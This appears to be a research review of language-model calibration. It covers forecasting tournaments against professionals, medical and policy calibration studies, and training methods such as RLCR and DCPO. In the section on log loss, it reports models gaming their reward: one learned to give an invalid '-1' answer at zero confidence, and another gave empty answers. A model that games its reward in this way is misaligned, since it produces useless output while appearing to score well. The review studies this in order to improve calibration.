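Bots have caught up with professional forecasters within about a year. In each FutureEval season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

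where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the averages:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

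Scores like these indirectly limit how overconfident the bots could have been. Suppose a set of events each has an 80% chance of happening, and the professionals forecast 80% while the bots forecast 99%. Relative to the professionals, the bots gain 21 points when an event happens and lose 300 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 43 points per question. Bots that overconfident could hardly have tied with the professionals unless they also knew much more about the events.

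Milder overconfidence would be harder to detect. A forecaster who says 90% when 80% is correct loses about 4 points per question, and the margin of error in the spring comparison ran from −4.9 to +2.4. A calibration curve would show such errors more directly, because a total score mixes calibration with discrimination.

People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was in first place on August 20 and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. An AI won the contest for the first time in September. AFP reported in October, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that AI systems had finished first and second.

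ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on these a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. A program generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking up past rates gives AI systems an advantage.

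The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that systems anchored to market prices will change their forecasts whenever the market moves, even when a news story is best ignored. It adds that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's client work, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

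All of these contests rank forecasters against one another. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so forecasters have to be compared on the same questions. Calibration has an absolute standard, but a rank doesn't show how close a forecaster comes to it.

### A model or the system around it

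The winning bots almost always use more than one model or prompt. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Even Metaculus's simple in-house bots search the internet and combine five forecasts. The best of them placed only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, although a similar bot had come second of 96 a year earlier.

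Search can improve a forecast by making the question easier, so that the same confidence is better justified, but it doesn't always help. When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news snippets to each of their 150 questions, accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models and rose for GPT-5, though the changes were small enough to be due to chance. One model had been 85% sure that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines about a possible increase, it switched incorrectly to "yes" with 65% confidence.

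Adding more forecasts doesn't always help. The summer's ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak forecasters can make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

The tournament results are therefore evidence about systems that contain reasoning models. They don't show that a person who asks a chatbot for one forecast will get a calibrated number. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems, but this refers to overall forecasting skill, which could improve without a similar improvement in calibration.

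### If developers train on forecasting questions

The recent results are strong evidence against one version of the hypothesis, that training on mathematics and code leaves models unable to handle uncertainty anywhere else. Models with that defect could not give useful probabilities for elections and wars, and averaging their forecasts would not raise them to the level of professionals. The comparison of reasoning levels is also evidence against this version. The training could still have a smaller effect, because a system could search well enough to make up for a model that is overconfident by a few points.

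Forecasting may no longer be clearly outside the domains where feedback was reliable, which would weaken this evidence. Once an election is over, a program can score a prediction about it as quickly as an algebra answer. Developers can collect thousands of past questions, withhold later news and reward forecasts that match the outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that training of this kind improved calibration on new questions. Some ForecastBench entrants say they use models they trained themselves, but the developers of the leading general-purpose models rarely disclose whether they train on forecasts.

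Good forecasts show different things depending on whether the model's training included forecasting. If it didn't, they show that calibration can survive training on mathematics and code, or transfer from it. If it did, they show that models can learn from outcomes that were once uncertain, but not how models behave on questions nobody has scored.

Researchers could use open models to separate the two explanations. If a model's published training mix contains no forecasting, they could make the before-and-after comparison that claim 2 requires using questions about later events. Both versions of the model would need the same news, and researchers should score a single forecast from each before any averaging or correction.

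Even then, the result would cover only questions that resolve. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges, and gives the example of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Whether the Democrats win or lose, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. A question about the effect of a rent cap has the same problem, because a city can't both adopt the cap and go without it over the same ten years.

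## Calibration in medicine and policy

Many questions in medicine and policy never get a definite answer. If a surgeon operates, no one learns whether the patient would have recovered without surgery. Researchers therefore test models on similar questions that have answers, and the value of the results depends on how closely those questions resemble the unanswered ones.

### Stand-ins for an answer key

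Exam questions are the easiest to score, but their writers have already picked out the relevant facts and often listed the possible answers. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, report that models are very good at naming a diagnosis once the data are complete but struggle at the start of a case, when there is little information. Good calibration on exam questions may therefore not extend to a patient who has just arrived.

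Confirmed diagnoses exist only for patients whose disease a biopsy, scan or other test could identify. Studies usually leave out patients whose diagnosis stayed uncertain, although low confidence would be most appropriate in those cases. Later outcomes, such as death or readmission to hospital, can be used to check a prediction about the treatment a patient received, but not a claim that another treatment would have worked better.

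Expert panels can judge questions that no test settles. One method is the script concordance test, in which the test-taker is given a case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and judges how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects how closely the answers agree with those of an expert panel. A model that shares the panel's mistakes will therefore score well.

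An answer that disagrees with an expert panel isn't always wrong. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared 160 chatbot answers with the majority view of experts who agreed only moderately. Sixty-eight answers differed from the majority view, but reviewers saw no safety concern in 19 of those, and some may have been reasonable alternatives.

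### Checks that need no answer key

Some overconfidence is visible without any key. Suppose exactly one of $K$ answers must be true, and a model gives a probability for each in a separate conversation. If the probabilities add up to $S$, their average is $S/K$. The share of the answers that are true is $1/K$, so average overconfidence is

$$\frac{S-1}{K},$$

whichever answer is true.

A model might give a 60% chance that a rent cap will reduce homelessness, a 30% chance that it will make no difference and a 40% chance that it will increase it. These add up to 130% instead of 100%, so the model is overconfident by an average of 10 points per statement. Subtracting 10 points from each would reduce the total squared error by 0.03, whichever outcome occurred.

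Checking whether a model's probabilities for competing answers sum to 1 detects only inconsistency. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% pass the check even if answers given 90% are right only half the time. The check is also uninformative if the prompt asks for all the probabilities at once and requires them to sum to 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses prompts that ask for a distribution over the possible answers, including on open-ended diagnosis.

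Agreement between models is a poor substitute for an answer key, because they can all make the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested how panels of models responded to evidence against their shared answers to medical questions. The panels abandoned 14.0 to 26.5% of their wrong answers and only 3.3 to 5.5% of their right ones. A panel's response to a challenge is therefore some evidence of whether its answer is right, but the panels still kept about three-quarters or more of their wrong answers.

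### Exam questions and invented cases

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After each question, they showed the model its answer and asked how certain it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
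| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

GPT-5, a reasoning model, had half the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, but most of this difference could come from GPT-5's higher accuracy. A model's average confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 97.4% for GPT-5 and 98.4% for GPT-4o. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equaled these limits and differed by only one percentage point.

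The models were best calibrated on skin diseases, with an average ECE of 0.041, and worst on social and preventive medicine, where they were overconfident and the average ECE was 0.141. Social and preventive medicine is the specialty closest to public policy, so this result is consistent with the idea that models are overconfident where feedback is poor. The hard-easy effect could also explain it, because the models got the fewest questions right in that specialty. Chance affects the scores too, since each specialty had only 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence on all 100 would have an ECE of about 0.024 on average.

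An ECE of 0.10 doesn't mean that at least one answer in every ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues say it does. ECE also counts underconfidence, so a model that is always right but reports 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10.

A pilot study by Nazzal (2026), *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, mainly found underconfidence in GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that does not reason at length. Nazzal created 45 short cases about older people with memory problems and gave the model each case with three different prompts. The model had to decide between Alzheimer-type dementia and cognitive problems caused by depression. The evidence varied in strength (strong, moderate or evenly balanced) and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The model got 93.5% of the 108 scored trials right, but its average confidence was 78.4%.

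The model was overconfident in one condition, where moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type dementia came with conflicting signs of depression. It was right in 44.4% of trials at 72.8% confidence, but that is only four of nine trials, drawn from three cases. Even if the trials had been independent, a model with a true accuracy of 72.8% would do this badly about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of twelve conditions. In Nazzal's analysis of all the trials, which is more informative, missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information had almost no effect on it.

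The overall underconfidence may come from how Nazzal built the answer key, which always counts the diagnosis favoured by the evidence as right. Suppose 80% of real patients with a certain set of symptoms had Alzheimer-type dementia. The ideal confidence in that diagnosis would be 80%, but a model that chose it every time with that confidence would score 100% and look underconfident by 20 points. The same problem affects the result for GPT-5.5, which was right in every scored trial with an average confidence of 78.6%.

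*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 clinical questions written so that a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which makes a brain bleed seem likely, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The models were overconfident when confidence was measured by agreement among 15 answers to each question.

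DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, scored 50%, so reasoning training made little difference to accuracy here. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of its 15 attempts, and eight correctly in at most four attempts. Such questions, like the quiz questions that Gigerenzer criticised, probably make a model look more overconfident than it would be on ordinary cases.

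### Medical images and real patients

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about X-rays and other scans. None was a reasoning model. Confidence, measured by agreement among 20 answers, exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Between the 2- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.1% and confidence rose from 86.0% to 95.4%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points.

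The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on open-ended questions than on those with a fixed choice, such as yes or no. When the researchers asked the medium-sized models to state their confidence, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.243 on fixed-choice questions and 0.419 on open-ended ones. Differences in difficulty could explain some of this, but fixed-choice tests may well understate the overconfidence that users encounter.

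Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on three sets of image questions:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 0.146 | 85% | 0.628 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445 | 90% | 0.533 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.656 | 89% | 0.486 |

Accuracy fell by 47 points from the easiest set to the hardest, but stated confidence seems to have stayed near 85 to 90%. On the hardest set, confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All the questions concern medical images, so a change of subject can't explain why overconfidence grew.

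Newer models did much better in a study of real patients, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 received a photograph and clinical details for each of 200 people with blisters or sores in the mouth. They had to choose among four rare autoimmune diseases and assign probabilities that summed to 100%, without seeing the biopsy results used as the answer key. Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

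Gemini had the lower ECE, at 0.083 compared with 0.251 for Claude. The models also placed each answer in one of three confidence bands, and these show that Claude's confidence was more useful:

| Confidence band | Claude: answers | Claude: right | Gemini: answers | Gemini: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49% | 18 | 22% | 0 | – |
| 50–79% | 94 | 98% | 72 | 72% |
| 80–100% | 88 | 100% | 128 | 94% |

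Claude was underconfident by these bands. Even if every answer had been at the top of its band, average confidence would have been 85.5%, below Claude's accuracy of 92%. But a doctor who rechecked only the 18 answers in the lowest band would have found 14 of Claude's 16 errors. The AUROC calculated from the table is 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini.

The task was easier in some ways because the researchers excluded patients with an uncertain diagnosis and the models knew that the answer was one of four diseases. The sample also had 50 patients with each disease, which is unlike any clinic. In 12 cases, both models mistook linear IgA disease for mucous membrane pemphigoid. In one mix of patients that Abou-Bakr and colleagues consider plausible for a clinic, pemphigoid is five times as common as linear IgA disease. If a patient's symptoms fit both diseases equally well, the right probability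 of pemphigoid rather than linear IgA disease is 83% in that clinic but 50% in the study. A model whose confidence is right for ordinary patients can therefore look overconfident in a balanced sample.

Results for treatment decisions also vary by model. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* used real-world data on hip impingement, a painful joint condition. GPT-5's confidence was strongly correlated with its accuracy, while DeepSeek-R1 gave high confidence to some wrong conclusions. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't lead to a single pattern of confidence. The correlation measures discrimination rather than calibration.

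### Open-ended diagnosis

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) comes closer to what a doctor does. In 191 difficult cases from neuroradiology, the model begins with only the patient's history and requests scans one at a time. After each request, it lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that sum to 1. A judge model then marks each diagnosis as correct, an acceptable alternative or neither. If $u$ is the total probability on diagnoses that are neither, the confidence score is

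$$(1-u) - u = 1 - 2u.$$

The published scores can therefore be converted back into $u$:

| Model | Final diagnosis score (0 to 1) | $u$, average over the workup | $u$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 | 25% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 30% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 30% | 44% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude assigned more probability to wrong diagnoses at the end of the workup than on average across it, even though they had seen more scans by then. They may have moved from several acceptable possibilities to a single wrong one, which would be a form of overconfidence.

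The score can't confirm this, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model scores highest by putting all its probability on the diagnosis most likely to be acceptable, so a calibrated model can score worse than an overconfident one. Gemini 3 Flash had the best confidence score and was also the judge.

A correct diagnosis in these cases could also be a guess. Even the best model both requested every essential scan and then reached an adequate diagnosis in only 30.9% of cases. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which also tests diagnosis as information arrives, found that the relation between confidence and accuracy varied by model.

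Script concordance tests directly measure how models respond to new information. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* compiled 750 such questions. According to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, the best of ten models scored 67.8%, and the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Overall, they did as well as first- or second-year medical students but worse than senior residents.

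AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the weak results to overconfidence. But the test's questions measure how much a model changes its view after a new finding, not how often it is right at a given level of confidence. A model that overreacts to an irrelevant finding could end up too confident in a diagnosis or not confident enough. *ER-Reason* (2025) applies the same method to real emergency department notes, using answers that physicians agreed on, so it too measures agreement with experts.

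### An economics exam with irrelevant details

Irrelevant details also misled models in economics. *Wrong and More Confident* tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a passage of about 37 words that looked useful but didn't change the correct answer. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each original problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The irrelevant passage did the most damage on problems that they rated easy:

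| Difficulty rating | Right without the passage | Right with it | Loss in points | Never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The last column explains part of the pattern. An irrelevant passage can't make a model do worse on a problem it never solves, and such cases were three times as common among the problems rated hardest as among those rated easiest. Excluding them weakens the link between rated difficulty and damage. The link is no longer statistically significant after also excluding problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time.

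Despite its title, the experiment asked models to rate how difficult a problem was, not how confident they were in an answer. They rated problems with the irrelevant passage as slightly easier, by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The repeated answers are better evidence. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, while a score for the answer's stability over five attempts fell only from 0.878 to 0.869. Using that stability as a measure of confidence would therefore have missed nearly all of the loss in accuracy.

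Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points of accuracy and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The passage made the reasoning models' answers slightly less stable and the other models' answers slightly more stable. Stability therefore gave slightly more warning of a problem in the reasoning models, the opposite of what the hypothesis about RLVR predicts.

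### From economic theory to policy

The exam includes problems about price ceilings, and a rent cap is a price ceiling. But an exam problem states the economic model and its numbers, so it has one derivable answer. In a real city, the demand curve is unknown. A reasoning model could be perfectly calibrated on the exam and still be overconfident about which economic model fits the city.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested eight models on measuring 14 social science concepts. GPT-5-mini ranked items best but had a calibration error of 0.466 and a Brier score of 0.438, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50%. The lowest calibration error, from token probabilities in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was still 0.180. Overconfidence in these measurements could distort research that informs policy, but measuring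 a concept differs from predicting a policy's effects.

There is little direct evidence about policy, because neither experiment measured how well models estimate a policy's chance of working. A more direct test would be to ask models for the probability that a social-science experiment found an effect, that a replication will succeed, or that a randomised trial of a policy will show a benefit. The results would have to be unpublished when the model's training ended.

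Forecasting a trial's result is different from forecasting the policy's effect. If a job-training scheme is certain to work and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the right forecast for a positive result is 80%. A positive result in one city also doesn't establish whether the scheme would work in another, which is often what a government wants to know.

### Disagreement over values

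Some disagreements about policy would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a rent cap has a 70% chance of letting 1,000 tenants stay in their homes, and a 50% chance of preventing 500 new homes from being built. If someone counts each tenant who stays as $+1$ and each lost home as $-v$, the expected value of the cap is

$$0.7 \times 1{,}000 - 0.5 \times 500\,v = 700 - 250v.$$

A person who sets $v$ at 2 gets +200 and supports the cap, while a person who sets it at 4 gets −300 and opposes it, even though they agree on both probabilities. The 70% and the 50% can in principle be calibrated, but $v$ cannot, because it describes how much someone cares about an outcome rather than how likely the outcome is.

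When a model is "80% sure" that a city should adopt a rent cap, that figure combines predictions about the cap's effects with a value judgment, so no set of outcomes could show whether it is right. Even if moral claims are true or false, as some philosophers hold, there is no agreed set of correct answers to check the model against. The model can still give separate probabilities for the cap's effects and explain which values would favour the cap.

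Medical decisions depend on values as well as probabilities. Two patients with the same chance of pain relief and the same risk of complications may reasonably make different choices about hip surgery. Experts who recommend different treatments may disagree about the odds or about which outcomes matter most. If researchers treat the majority's recommendation as the correct answer, they count both kinds of disagreement as errors, and a model can look overconfident when its advice suits a patient with different priorities.

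## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Ordinary RLVR bases the reward only on the answer, so a model has no incentive to state an honest probability. Damani and colleagues made the reward depend on the stated probability too, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained copies of one model on the same problems with and without the extra reward term, which is one of the comparisons needed to test claim 4. According to that claim, overconfidence comes from a learned tendency to treat every question as checkable, and not merely from the missing penalty for confident errors.

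### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that value and the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 50% confidence, they get 0.75 and −0.25.

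Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by reporting a confidence $q$ equal to the probability $p$ that its answer is right, which earns $p^2$ on average. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.64, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, so more accurate answers still earn more. A deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence has no calibration error, but it earns 0.

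RLCR weakens the incentive to guess without removing it. A guess with a 20% chance of being right, reported at 20% confidence, earns an average reward of 0.04, while "I don't know" at 0% confidence earns nothing. A model that follows this incentive will answer every question and report low confidence when it is guessing, which helps only users who see the confidence number.

### Why log loss can reward wrong answers

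The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't combine safely with a reward for correctness. If it replaces the Brier score, an honestly reported answer earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward with Brier score | Average reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
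| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With log loss, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns more reward than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for right answers would lower that threshold but couldn't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, "−1", with 0% confidence. With log loss, the model learned to answer "−1" almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

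The collapse didn't happen on HotpotQA, where the log-loss version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than the Brier version. But a model trained there on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness, soon gave empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence.

### How far the improvement carries

RLCR produced better calibration than RLVR on the tasks used for training, with almost the same accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model got 62.1% right with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the RLVR model. After training on mathematics, the RLCR model got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the RLVR model.

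Outside the training domain, expected calibration error (ECE) with the penalty was 0.21 after HotpotQA training and 0.25 after mathematics training, compared with 0.46 and 0.49 for RLVR. The penalty therefore roughly halved calibration error on questions to which it had never been applied. This suggests that RLVR models are poorly calibrated there because their training lacked the penalty, rather than because checkable problems taught them to be overconfident, since the mathematics problems were equally checkable in both runs. But the base model was already badly overconfident before any of this training, and the penalty could reduce overconfidence even if its absence didn't cause it.

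One question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The RLVR model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also named the wrong person, but it noted in its analysis that the name was not well known in the field and gave 25% confidence.

The averages conceal errors in both directions. These are the RLCR results on the four test sets that were off-domain for both training runs:

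| Test set | After HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE | After mathematics: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1%, 0.34 | 12.0%, 0.54 |
| GPQA | 41.5%, 0.16 | 43.3%, 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8%, 0.06 | 61.0%, 0.10 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3%, 0.30 | 90.1%, 0.34 |

On CommonsenseQA, fewer than one answer in ten was wrong, so most of the calibration error there must be underconfidence. The HotpotQA-trained model's average confidence seems to have been about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two sets but confidence differed by only about 15, which is a strong hard-easy effect. RLCR lowered the model's overall confidence much more than it improved its ability to distinguish hard subjects from easy ones, as the calibration course did for the Canadian intelligence analysts.

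A forecaster who states the average accuracy $a$ for every question gets a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. The mathematics-trained model got 50.9% of the off-domain questions right, so this constant forecast would have scored 0.25. The model scored 0.28, so its stated confidence was less accurate by this measure than the constant forecast. The HotpotQA-trained model did better, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. However, nobody knows the average accuracy on a new subject in advance, and both models were far better than their RLVR counterparts, which scored 0.49 and 0.46.

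Training on HotpotQA may have generalized better than training on mathematics because two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions lacked some of the necessary evidence, so the model had to learn when to report low confidence. The mathematics problems all contained the information needed to solve them. This is a guess, since the two runs also differed in subject and prompt.

### The reward and the written analysis

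RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence number, so both the training and the analysis could affect their results. To separate these effects, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model's prompt and removed it from the RLCR model's prompt.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE off-domain | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
|---|---|---|---|
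| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward lowered off-domain ECE by 0.18 to 0.20, while the analysis lowered it by only 0.05 to 0.07. The RLCR model without analysis had still practised writing analyses throughout training, so the test shows how much the analysis matters when the model answers, but not whether it was needed during training.

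The model's confidence was also fairly stable when it analysed the same answer several times. But off-domain, when it gave different answers to the same question, the probabilities it assigned them often added up to more than 100%, which is inconsistent if only one can be right.

### Retests by other groups

Two later projects trained models on mathematics and tested them on general questions. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used six off-domain test sets, including StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used eight, mostly trivia and reading comprehension. The table also gives mathematics accuracy from two other projects that did not test their models on general questions.

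| Experiment | Model | Mathematics accuracy: RLVR → RLCR | Off-domain ECE: before, RLVR, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.45, 0.49, 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.49, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.34, 0.48, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.44, 0.53, 0.28 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.47, 0.52, 0.31 |
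| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% → 56.5% | – |

RLCR had a much lower ECE than RLVR in every off-domain test. The retests also add evidence that plain RLVR on mathematics harms calibration in other domains. In Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B run, off-domain accuracy fell by 4 points while ECE rose by 14, so confidence seems to have risen by about 10 points.

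RLCR's effect on accuracy is less consistent. It lowered mathematics accuracy in six of the seven comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.4 points, and raised it in the other.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is built into rewards like RLCR's. Their argument concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes a model's parameters. For one question, let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the response. Write $J$ for average accuracy and $C$ for average confidence, and suppose the calibration loss is $(C-J)^2$. A suitably scaled product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient is positive if they agree and negative if they conflict. Ma and colleagues' derivation gives

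$$-2(C-J)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

This is negative for an overconfident model whose right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones. Intuitively, training can lower average confidence by making confident responses rarer, and those responses are more often right.

However, the derivation holds $J$ fixed in the calibration loss, although $J$ is the model's own accuracy and changes during training. If $J$ can change, the product becomes

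$$2(C-J)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr].$$

The covariance equals $J(1-J)$ times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance, $J(1-J)$. For an overconfident model, the product is therefore never negative. Getting more answers right itself reduces overconfidence, so the two aims don't conflict.

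RLCR's reward may be another reason for the loss. At confidence $q$, a right answer receives $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one receives $-q^2$. The difference is $2q$, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under the plain reward. A model that accurately reports low confidence on hard problems would then get only a weak signal about how to solve them.

Ma and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When both models stated their confidence, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on the very hard 2024 AIME problems (32.8% versus 40.0%) but more accurate on the easier MATH-500 (90.2% versus 88.0%). But the AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to about two problems. Dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation would also restore much of the lost signal, so this explanation needs a direct test.

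### Separate rewards for separate parts of a response

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer receive a reward of 1 or 0, while the confidence receives a reward for being close to a target. Each reward affects only the tokens in its part of the response.

The target confidence is halfway between the answer's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of its group. If two of eight answers are right, the group's accuracy is 25%, so the target is 62.5% for the right answers and 12.5% for the wrong ones. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, while including the answer's own mark helps the model learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

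Across five mathematics tests, DCPO got 60.8% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without separate rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

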